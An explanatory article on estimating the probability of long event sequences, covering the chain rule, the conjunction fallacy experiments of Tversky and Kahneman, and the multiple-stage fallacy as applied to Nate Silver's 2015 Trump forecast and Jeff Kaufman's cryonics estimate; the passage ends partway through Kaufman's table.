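# Estimating the probability of a long sequence of events: multiplying its details or asking for its key steps

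## The probability of an exact sequence and of an outcome it contains

Forecasts often describe a sequence of events, such as how a technology will develop over ten years or how a dispute between two countries could turn into a war. The probability that events unfold exactly as the forecaster wrote them can be much lower than the probability of the final outcome, which other paths could also lead to. A long, detailed sequence is almost certain not to happen exactly as described, even if its outcome is likely. Forecasters of politics, and more recently of advanced AI, have disagreed sharply about how to estimate the probability of an outcome from the steps leading to it.

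### Events and how they combine

In probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the separate possibilities in it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of throwing a ten with a pair of dice. That can happen in three ways: a four and a six, a six and a four, or two fives. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, so the probability of a ten is 3/36, or 1/12.

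A conjunction is the event that several things all happen ("A and B"). With the same dice, a throw that is both a ten and a double can only be two fives, so its probability is 1/36. A disjunction is the event that at least one of several things happens ("A or B"). Six throws are doubles and two others make ten, so the probability of a ten or a double is 8/36. A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B given that A has happened. Three throws make ten, and one of them is a double, so P(double|ten) is 1/3.

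A conjunction cannot be more probable than any one of its parts, because every way for A and B both to happen is also a way for A to happen. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this holds whether or not A and B are related, and whatever probabilities a person assigns to them. A disjunction cannot be less probable than any of its parts.

The chain rule gives the exact size of a conjunction. For two events it is

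P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

With the dice, the probability of a ten is 1/12 and the probability of a double given a ten is 1/3, and 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36, which agrees with the direct count. The order makes no difference. The probability of a double is 1/6, the probability of a ten given a double is also 1/6, and the product is again 1/36. For a longer list of events the rule continues in the same way:

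P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

Each factor after the first is a probability conditional on everything earlier in the list. For example, the probability that the first three cards dealt from a shuffled pack are all aces is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525, because each ace dealt leaves one fewer ace and one fewer card in the pack. Using 4/52 for all three cards would give 1 in 2,197, more than twice the correct probability.

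Events are independent when the earlier ones don't change the probabilities of the later ones. The chain rule then reduces to multiplying the probabilities of the individual events. Flips of a fair coin are independent because the coin has the same chance of landing heads after five heads as after five tails.

### Twenty flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times and writes down the results in order. Before the first flip, a friend predicts the whole record:

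T H T T H H H T H T T H T H T T H T H T

By the chain rule, the probability that the friend is right in every place is the product of 20 factors of 1/2, which is 1/1,048,576. Every other sequence of 20 heads and tails has the same probability, including 20 heads in a row. One of these sequences must occur, so something with a probability below one in a million happens every time anyone flips a coin 20 times.

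The friend's sequence contains three heads in a row, at flips 5, 6 and 7. The probability of getting at least three heads in a row somewhere in the 20 flips is about 79%. Each exact sequence that contains such a run is as improbable as the friend's prediction, but there are 825,259 of them, and any one of them produces the outcome.

Nobody has to write out a million sequences to get that number. It is easier to count the sequences that lack three heads in a row and subtract. A sequence without three heads in a row must begin in one of three ways: with a tail, with a head and then a tail, or with two heads and then a tail. After that opening, the remaining flips can be anything that itself lacks three heads in a row. So if w(n) stands for the number of n-flip sequences without three heads in a row,

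w(n) = w(n−1) + w(n−2) + w(n−3).

The two sequences of one flip and the four of two flips are too short to contain three heads in a row. Of the eight sequences of three flips, seven don't contain three heads in a row. Each later count is the sum of the three before it, which gives 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81 and so on, up to 223,317 for 20 flips. Subtracting this from the 1,048,576 possible sequences leaves 825,259 that do contain three heads in a row, which matches the entry for 20 flips in *A050231* in OEIS, a public catalogue of number sequences.

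Mathematicians call these sums of three the tribonacci numbers, by analogy with the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the previous two. In *Systematic Enumeration of Fundamental Quantities Involving Runs in Binary Strings*, Balado and Silvestre (2026) trace questions about unbroken runs of successes to Abraham de Moivre. They name Pierre-Simon Laplace as the earliest author they know of to approach these questions with formulas that calculate each case from shorter ones. Schilling (1990) used the same method to find the exact distribution of the longest run of heads.

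As the number of flips grows, the two probabilities move in opposite directions:

| Flips | Probability of one exact sequence | Sequences without three heads in a row | Probability of three heads in a row somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 24 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 504 | 50.8% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 223,317 | 78.7% |
| 30 | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | 98,950,096 | 90.8% |

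Each extra flip halves the probability of any exact sequence and gives three heads in a row one more place to occur. With only three flips, the two probabilities are equal because only one sequence contains three heads in a row. By 30 flips, the probability of any exact sequence is less than one in a billion, while the probability of getting three heads in a row somewhere is above 90%.

### Incidental details, key steps and routes

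In the friend's prediction, the three heads at flips 5, 6 and 7 are enough to produce the outcome. The other 17 flips are incidental details, which could be different without changing the outcome. They account for nearly all the improbability of the full sequence. The probability of heads at flips 5, 6 and 7 is 1/8, and requiring the other 17 flips to match as well divides that probability by 131,072.

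A route is a set of events that together suffice for the outcome. For example, "heads on flips 5, 6 and 7" is a route to three heads in a row. A route is made up of key steps, which are events that must happen for the outcome to occur by that route, each described no more specifically than necessary. "Heads on flip 5" is a key step in this example. "Heads on flip 5, with the coin landing near the edge of the table" is too narrow, because where the coin lands is incidental.

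The words "by the route in question" are needed because the outcome can still happen after one route to it fails. If flip 5 comes up tails, the friend's prediction is wrong and flips 5, 6 and 7 can't all be heads, but three heads in a row can still occur elsewhere. Counting as before, but with a tail at flip 5, gives a probability of 73.7% that they will, compared with 78.7% before the first flip. Even if flips 5, 6 and 7 are all tails, the probability is 68.9%. Three heads in a row can start at any flip from 1 to 18, so there are 18 routes of this kind.

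Adding the probabilities of the 18 routes gives too high a total because the routes overlap. A sequence with five heads in a row contains three routes, so it gets counted three times. Each route has a probability of 1/8, and the sum is 2.25, which cannot be a probability. Treating the routes as independent gives about 91%, which is still too high because routes tend to succeed or fail together. For example, heads on flips 5, 6 and 7 raise the chance of heads on flips 6, 7 and 8 from 1/8 to 1/2.

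One sound method is to divide the outcome into cases that cannot happen together. Balado and Silvestre divide it by the flip that completes the first stretch of three heads. If that is flip 10, then flips 8, 9 and 10 must be heads, flip 7 must be a tail (otherwise flip 9 would have completed the stretch), and the first six flips must contain no three heads in a row, which leaves 44 possibilities for them. The last ten flips can be anything, so there are 44 × 1,024, or 45,056, such sequences. Adding up the counts for every flip from 3 to 20 gives 825,259 again, with no sequence counted twice.

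The average number of successes is yet another quantity. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives a formula for the average number of separate runs of heads of at least a given length. For runs of three or more in 20 flips, the average is 1.19. This is the sum of the probabilities that a run starts at each flip, which are 1/8 for flip 1 and 1/16 for each of flips 2 to 18, where the run also needs a tail just before it. About 21% of sequences have no such run, but the average is above 1 because other sequences have two or more.

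It is easy to see which coin flips matter, but a forecaster has to decide which details of a real sequence do. Suppose a planner writes that a town will have a new bridge by 2035: the council votes for it next spring, a national grant pays half the cost, a certain local firm wins the contract, and the mayor opens the bridge in June 2034. If the outcome is a bridge in use by 2035, the season of the vote, the source of the money, the name of the firm and the month of the opening are incidental. The key steps on this route are that the council approves a bridge, the council finds the money, and some builder finishes in time. Another route may be that a private company builds a toll bridge, so the council doesn't have to find any money. Which details are incidental depends on the outcome being forecast. If the owner of the local firm wants to know whether to hire more staff, the firm winning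 the contract is a key step.

### Two opposite errors

People can believe a detailed story too readily, even though adding a detail can never make the whole story more probable. The simplest example is the conjunction fallacy, in which a person judges "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. People can also dismiss an outcome because one detailed story of it is improbable, even though the outcome might come about in many other ways. A related mistake is the multiple-stage fallacy, named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a person lists many stages, gives each a middling probability, multiplies them, and gets too low an answer.

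The second mistake is easy to avoid with coins. The friend's exact prediction has less than one chance in a million, but it is easy to imagine other sequences with three heads in a row. A forecast usually presents one story and leaves readers to think of the alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities using scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

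Multiplying 20 factors of 1/2 gives the right probability for the friend's exact record, and multiplying three gives the right probability for heads on flips 5, 6 and 7. Neither product is the probability of three heads in a row somewhere in the record. By the chain rule, a product is correct whenever each factor is the correct probability of its event given all the earlier ones. People can still disagree about whether to include incidental details as well as key steps, and whether to include one route or all of them. They can also disagree about the probabilities themselves, except in cases like coins and dice, where the set-up determines them. In other cases, as Tversky and Kahneman observe, probability theory only limits how a person's probabilities may relate to one another. Two careful people can therefore multiply the same steps correctly and reach very different answers.

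## Why added detail makes a sequence seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman studied the conjunction fallacy with more than 3,000 people and dozens of problems. In most of the problems, participants judged a short statement and a longer one that added a fitting detail, and they often rated the longer one as more probable.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known problem is about a fictional woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations.

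In the main study, participants ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least probable. Three of these were that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both, and the other five were fillers. Among 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller". The figure was 90% among 53 graduate students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85% among 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. This ranking is wrong because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

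Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the relation between the statements easier to see. They showed 142 undergraduates only the two statements, and 85% still chose the longer one. They reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more probable. When they asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Training in statistics did help once the comparison was this plain. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% rated the longer one as more probable.

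The error depends on the description of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman told participants only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less likely than either of its parts.

### Forecasters and an invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar experiment at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would also occur in 1983.

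The geometric mean of the estimates (an average that gives less weight to a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The estimate for the longer story was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction.

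The added detail in this problem is a possible cause of the outcome. Other problems that added a cause or a motive gave similar results. In one, 245 students estimated the probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The mean estimate was 3.1% among those who read that an earthquake in California caused the flood, and 2.2% among those who read about a flood anywhere in North America, from any cause. In another problem, students ranked what the police might conclude about a businessman under investigation. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

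### Betting on a sequence of die rolls

The die problem is the closest of these experiments to the coin flips, because it involves an actual sequence and anyone can calculate the probabilities. A die has four green faces (G) and two red faces (R). An experimenter rolls it 20 times and records the colours in order. Each participant picks one of three sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, and wins $25 if it appears on successive rolls anywhere in the record.

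GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green roll added at the front, so whenever GRGRRR appears, a bet on RGRRR also wins. RGRRR can win alone if it comes after a red roll or at the start of the record.

The probability of green on any roll is 2/3 and the probability of red is 1/3. For five given rolls, such as rolls 4 to 8, the probability of RGRRR is

1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/243.

For GRGRRR, the roll before these must also be green, so the probability is

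2/3 × 2/243 = 4/729.

Since 2/243 is the same as 6/729, the extra roll removes a third of the probability. The bet pays if the sequence appears anywhere in the 20 rolls, which gives the shorter sequence 16 possible starting places and the longer one 15. Dividing the cases by where the sequence first appears, as with the coins, gives the probabilities in the fourth column:

| Sequence | Share of green | Probability on given rolls | Probability somewhere in 20 rolls | Participants choosing it for real money |
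|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGRRR | 1/5 | 6/729 | 12.5% | 33% |
| GRGRRR | 1/3 | 4/729 | 8.1% | 65% |
| GRRRRR | 1/6 | 2/729 | 4.1% | 2% |

Tversky and Kahneman gave the problem to 260 students, 125 of whom played for real money. Nearly two thirds of those 125 chose GRGRRR, which cut their chance of winning by about a third. The share was almost the same (62%) when the money was imaginary. When the extra green came at the end, where it should be easier to spot, 63% of 59 students still preferred RGRRRG to RGRRR.

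Another 88 students read two arguments, one that the shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, and one that the longer sequence is closer to the expected share of green. The first, correct argument convinced 76% of them. But in a similar test with Linda, 65% of 58 students preferred the argument that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

### Judging fit instead of probability

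Tversky and Kahneman attribute these results to representativeness, their term for how well an outcome fits a person's idea of what produces it. People asked for a probability tend to judge this fit instead, because that judgment comes to mind without effort. A detail can improve the fit even though it lowers the probability. "Bank teller" fits Linda badly, and adding "feminist" makes the description sound more like her. The die should come up green two thirds of the time, and GRGRRR is closer to that than RGRRR is.

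To test this, they asked other people to judge only the fit. Of 88 students, 85% ranked Linda as most like a feminist, then a feminist bank teller, then a bank teller. Across the eight statements, the average rankings by fit and by probability correlated at 0.98. For the die, 88% of 50 people ranked GRGRRR as the most representative sequence and GRRRRR as the least. These were also the most and least popular bets.

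In the Poland example, an invasion would be a good reason to break off relations, and it is easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the high conditional probability then raises people's estimate of the conjunction. They tested the importance of such links by asking students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the conjunction. When the conjunction was instead that one man had had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man was over 55, only 29% of 90 students chose it.

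Some later results are hard to explain by fit. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991), who asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. Participants had no typical alien in mind, but when the separate events were equally probable, they made the error as often as in problems like Linda's. They also made it just as often when the conjunction joined statements about two different people, such as Linda being a feminist and Bill (a dull man from another of the original problems) playing jazz. Such a conjunction doesn't describe any one person, so it can't be a better description of Linda.

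### Misunderstood questions

Some critics think that participants reason well but understand the question differently from the experimenters. "Probable" can mean plausible in everyday speech. "And" sometimes joins two groups, as when a club invites "members and guests" and means anyone who is either. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", a reader may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

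If people read the shorter statement in that last way, they may have made no error. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that most bank tellers are probably not feminists, even those who once went on anti-nuclear marches, so "bank teller" should still rank higher. This is not very convincing, because someone who is sure that Linda is a feminist will expect her to be one in any job. The error also occurs when nobody sees both statements, which is better evidence that it is a real error. When 86 students each saw a list with only one version, the average rank was 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky likewise argues that the forecasters who read only about a suspension had no reason to take it as a suspension without an invasion of Poland.

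Tversky and Kahneman also checked how people understood "and", using a problem about the tennis player Björn Borg. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results if Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" above "lose the first set". They then gave 56 other people sequences of sets won and lost, such as a loss, two wins, a loss and a win, and asked which results each sequence matched. Nearly all understood the results in the standard way. These were not the people who had made the error, and the task may have encouraged a stricter reading, but misunderstanding cannot have been common. The effect also appeared in the earthquake and murder problems, which had no "and" between the events, and in the die problem, which used neither "and" nor "probable".

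A more recent version of the argument is that people judge how surprising an event would be. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, point out that people usually expect to learn something from events. Four heads in a row might suggest that a coin is biased, while four heads and then two tails look more ordinary, so the longer sequence is less surprising. In their experiments, the effect weakened when they reworded the problems to leave less to learn, and when participants could first learn how the events came about. This could explain some answers about people and politics. But Tversky and Kahneman had already considered almost the same coin example and replied that it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising sequence. Bets on the die pay according to what happens, however surprising it is, and most students still chose the longer sequence.

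### Asking for numbers of people

The error becomes less common when people count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of 117 students made the error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many men were over 55. The researchers think that counting helps people picture one group inside another.

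The psychologist Ralph Hertwig went further and claimed that asking for numbers of people removes the effect, and that earlier results came partly from people reading "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group. He and Kahneman tested this together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked different participants how many of 100 people like Linda fit different descriptions. Asking for numbers did not by itself remove the effect. But in an experiment without filler questions, the wording mattered. The average answer was 21.4 for "bank tellers", 30.4 for "bank tellers and feminists", and only 21.8 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread.

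That difference did not appear when Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with many more people. For *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, they recruited 1,032 participants and published their plan before collecting the data. The average answers for Linda were 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 with the clearer wording, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the Linda result. The same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and gave average answers of 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists". The new study therefore did not find the effect for James, which the original study had found in some of its experiments. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,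 lists this as the only replication of the 2001 study and describes the outcome as mixed.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that the Linda error was also less common when people could earn a little money for a correct answer, and far less common when they could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. They doubt that the error matters much for real economic decisions. Money does not always reduce the error, however, since a $25 prize made no difference in the die bets.

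### Random noise in judgment

Costello and Watts offer a different kind of explanation, in which people follow probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling a sample of past cases and counting how many contain the event. For each case, there is a small probability d of miscounting, either by missing the event or by counting it when it was absent. The average estimate of P(A) is then

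(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d.

This pushes low probabilities up and high ones down. Suppose the true probability is 5% for bank teller and 4.5% for feminist bank teller, and d is 5%. The average estimates are then 9.5% and 9.05%. These are so close that a person will often give the conjunction the higher estimate by chance, but in this version of the model that should happen no more than half the time. People make the error much more often than that in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts therefore added the assumption that people miscount conjunctions more often than single events, because they have to check two things. If d is 9% for conjunctions, the average estimate for feminist bank teller rises to 12.7%, and most people will make the error.

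The model explains why the error is common for some conjunctions and rare for others. It should be most common when one event is improbable, the other is probable, and the improbable event is much more likely if the other happens. Costello and Watts compared a simulation with data from Fisk and Pidgeon (1996), whose participants made the error in 7% to 84% of cases, depending on the conjunction. The correlation between the simulated and observed rates was 0.95, but the observed rates were among the simulation's inputs, so the agreement is partly due to fitting the model to the data. For the conjunction with the highest observed error rate, the simulation gave a rate of 66% instead of 84%, and an average probability estimate of 22% instead of the 42% that people gave.

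Noise can account for the aliens and for conjunctions about two different people, which fit does not explain. It can also explain why the heart attack problem becomes easier when the age belongs to another man. It explains the die less well. If people misjudge longer sequences more, the error should favor GRRRRR as well as GRGRRR, but only 2% bet on GRRRRR. Random mistakes also don't explain why students who read two arguments about Linda preferred the one about resemblance.

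The errors may have more than one cause. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave people descriptions like Linda's and games with coloured poker chips. In the games, participants chose between one player, who had to draw a certain colour, and a team of two, who both had to draw it. Adults who made more errors on one task tended to make more on the other, which suggests a shared cause. But when adults had to think aloud, they made fewer errors about people and no fewer about the chips. If quick judgments of fit caused both kinds of error, slowing down to think aloud should have reduced both.

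### Burdensome details in forecasts

Yudkowsky applied these experiments to predictions about technology in *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that a forecaster can make a story about the future sound more convincing by adding details, even though each one makes it less probable. He advises readers to treat every detail as a burden on the story and ask how the forecaster could know it. In one of his examples, China refuses to abide by an international control agreement, an arms race follows, and humanity ends up in a war fought with nanotechnology. A reader with good reason to expect such an arms race would still need a separate reason to think that China will start it.

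Yudkowsky suggests that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters in Istanbul, and that they should have lowered their estimate by at least a factor of four. The 1983 figures differ by a factor of about 3.4, so dividing the higher estimate by that amount would only make the two equal. The estimate for both an invasion and a breakdown in relations should be lower still if relations could also break down without an invasion.

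However, the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. A reader who commented on *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that a forecaster can't tell which of two estimates to change just from their inconsistency. The forecasters who read about the invasion may have estimated too high because the story fitted together well. Or those who read only about the suspension may have estimated too low because they didn't think of an invasion or other possible causes. Yudkowsky also recognises this possibility, and says that thinking of reasons for a suspension might have helped them, since the question was about a suspension for any reason. If their estimate was too low, the better correction is to raise it.

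The experiments also don't show how often people overrate detailed forecasts elsewhere, since Tversky and Kahneman say they designed the problems to produce this error. They compared people's estimates with the rules of probability and with each other, but did not test whether forecasters who tell detailed stories are less accurate.

An added detail still makes the whole story less likely, but not its outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to a suspension of relations for any reason, and 0.4% to a suspension together with an invasion of Poland. If she adds that the invasion will begin in October, and thinks this has a 25% chance given the rest, the probability of her story falls to 0.1%. The probability of a suspension is still 1%, because she has only described more exactly one way it could happen. Similarly, a reader who doubts that China would be the country to break the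 agreement has reason to doubt that story, but the war could still begin with another country breaking it.

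## How multiplying many stages drives an estimate down

Someone who has learned to distrust detailed stories may list everything that has to happen for an outcome, give each item a probability and multiply the probabilities. Nate Silver, the editor of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight, did this in his August 2015 article "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" and put Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

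Yudkowsky wrote about the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using Silver's article as his main example. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", and he warned that such arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

### Silver's six stages

Silver called his stages "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". He thought Trump had to survive all six and had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six factors of 1/2 gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

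By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. If he still had a 50% chance at each of the last two, his chance of the nomination was 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at about 75%, or an average of 87% for each remaining stage. The New York Review of Books reported that after the votes on March 15 it was still unclear whether Trump would win a majority of delegates, and that Harry Enten, also of FiveThirtyEight, expected him to fall just short.

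The gap between 25% and 75% suggests that Silver made an error, but doesn't prove it. In August he had to allow for every way in which Trump might pass the first four stages, including barely passing them. A 25% chance of passing the last two could be right on average if, say, a quarter of those ways left Trump with a 75% chance and the others left him with about 8%. But it is hard to see why a candidate who had passed four difficult stages would usually have so little chance at the last two. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and thought that Silver's mistake was more likely in the numbers for the late stages. Replacing the factors for the last two stages with the markets' 75% gives 1/16 × 0.75, or 4.7%, which is three times the original product but still low.

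### Silver's own account

Silver raised his estimate as the race went on, but Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that it was still only 12 or 13% in early January 2016. No state had voted by then, so Trump had passed two stages at most. Leaving the other four at 50% would have given about 6%, so Silver was no longer using his original numbers.

In May 2016 Nate Silver published a long account of what had gone wrong with the early forecasts of Trump's chances. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't just get unlucky" but had made a big mistake. Their early forecasts were educated guesses rather than the output of a statistical model. Silver still thought that history made Trump an underdog, but there had been too few comparable races to justify such a low probability. He also thought he had learned too much from the 2012 campaign, when he criticised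 experts for dismissing Herman Cain, another outsider, and Cain dropped out a month later.

Silver suggested that his starting estimate should have been 10 to 12%. Six stages at 70% each would give 11.8%. A forecaster might easily hesitate between 50% and 70% for a single stage, but over six stages that choice changes the estimate by a factor of 7.5.

Sam Wang, who analyses election polls at Princeton, thought that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond the data. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) agreed with Silver that the lack of a real statistical model was a problem. On this view, Silver went wrong in choosing the probabilities, and he could have made the same mistake with a single guess, as many people did. Mayer (2015), in *Why Trump*, wrote that he, like most pundits and political scientists, had not seen Trump's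 rise coming, and few of them can have reached their forecasts by multiplying six stages.

The 2% estimate may also have been fair. Events with a 2% probability should happen about one time in 50, and one surprising nomination can't rule out that this was one of those times. Trump's win is six times as probable under an estimate of 12% as under one of 2%, but if forecasts were judged by one result alone, the best forecast of anything that happened would always have been 100%. Silver similarly noted that it is hard to judge a forecast by one event, and he warned against hindsight bias, but he still concluded that his early forecasts were overconfident.

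According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. Silver wrote his article near the start of that period, when Trump could still have faded quickly. The evidence against his 2% estimate is therefore weaker than the evidence against keeping a low estimate into the winter.

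### Yudkowsky's list of errors

Yudkowsky's main charge is that forecasters multiply probabilities without making the later ones conditional on the earlier ones. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver probably pictured how the Trump he knew in 2015 would do at collecting delegates. The chain rule requires the chances of a Trump who had already won through to March. In the two-dice example, multiplying the separate probabilities of a ten and a double makes the same mistake and gives 1/72 instead of 1/36. The mistake can also make an estimate too high, as ignoring the earlier cards did with the three aces. In forecasts of success, it usually makes the estimate too low, because success at one stage tends to be a good sign for the next.

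The chain rule is still true for any number of events. One critic of the label "multiple stage fallacy" joked that believing the equation is false is a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". People misuse the label when they dismiss an estimate just because it multiplies many probabilities. To show that an estimate is too low, they have to find a probability that should be higher or a stage that doesn't have to happen.

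Even a forecaster who knows the rule may apply it badly. Yudkowsky thinks that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. In August 2015 a forecaster could say "suppose Trump wins the early states" and still picture the candidate he expected to lose them. By March he had seen the victories and learned which of his beliefs about Republican voters were wrong. Kaufman agrees that this is a weakness of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, although its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

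Yudkowsky (2017) gives an invented example in *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue about his plan to write a Harry Potter story. He gives himself a 10% chance of a very large success. A sceptic named Pat gets him to name the key factors and multiplies four of them: 80% for staying enthusiastic, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for getting the story he imagines onto the page, and 50% for learning quickly enough. The product is 5%, before any allowance for how readers will react. Yudkowsky objects that these factors depend on one another, since he is more likely to write fast if he stays enthusiastic. Pat offers to ask for conditional probabilities, and Yudkowsky replies that Pat would have given the same numbers for those.

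Another error is to treat a stage as required when the outcome can happen without it. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky complains that nobody in Pat's model ever tries harder or repairs what has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's story did become the most reviewed of more than 500,000 on its website. By 2014 he had slowed down and still hadn't finished it, so he arguably failed at the stage "writing fast enough" and succeeded anyway. In 2016 Yudkowsky did not think this error had been critical to Silver's estimate. But Trump went on to win enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, and a candidate with a secure majority has little left to survive in the "endgame" stage. Multiplying by another 50% for that stage would then halve the estimate for no good reason.

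The dialogue is weak evidence that the method fails, because Yudkowsky wrote both sides and published it after the story had succeeded. The story's success also can't show whether 5% or 10% was the better estimate. Pat's overall guess before multiplying these factors was 0.1%, which was much further from Yudkowsky's number than the product was.

The last error on Yudkowsky's list is a reluctance to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If people tend to give every stage a middling probability, whoever chooses the stages can make the final estimate as low as they like by adding more. Yudkowsky says a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

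### The effect of the number of stages

The longer the list, the more this reluctance matters:

| Number of stages | Total at 50% each | Total at 80% each | Total at 95% each | Probability needed at each stage for a 90% total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.2% | 73.5% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 59.9% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 0.000006% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 99.6% |

These totals use the same probability at every stage, but for a given number of stages, the total depends only on the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a total of T over n stages, that mean must be the nth root of T. Someone who is fairly sure of each of 24 stages, and gives each one 95%, ends up with a total of 29%. To reach 90%, their average chance of failure at each stage would have to be only about 1 in 230.

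A high conditional probability may be reasonable if most of the difficulty lies in the earlier stages. For example, once a town has approved a bridge, found the money and hired a builder, you could easily give a 99% probability that the builder will order some steel. Such numbers can still look reckless, especially to people who have read that events given a 90% probability often happen less than 90% of the time.

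Dividing a stage into smaller ones should not change the overall probability. If a stage has a 90% probability, the probabilities of its two halves must multiply to 90%, as 95% and 94.7% do. A person who gives 90% to the whole and then 95% to each of ten parts has contradicted herself, because the parts multiply to 60%. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, she can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer to change. Her estimates for the parts may be too low, or her estimate for the whole may be too high because she hadn't thought about what could go wrong.

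The same reluctance can push an estimate up when someone lists many ways for an outcome to happen. Ten independent ways with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 1%, the correct figure is just under 10%.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's other example from 2016 was an estimate about cryonics by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had heard guesses, given without reasons, that put the chance of revival anywhere from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million. Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, first worked out what chance would persuade him to sign up. He reckoned that he would pay at most $10,000 a year for certain revival. Membership and life insurance cost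 about $300 a year, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33.

He then listed 31 things that could go wrong. The version he posted on LessWrong, Kaufman's *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, has these totals:

| Part of the process | Items | Chance that something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen in good condition | 13 | 86% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | 80% |
| Being revived | 10 | 93% |
| Anything else | 1 | 5% |

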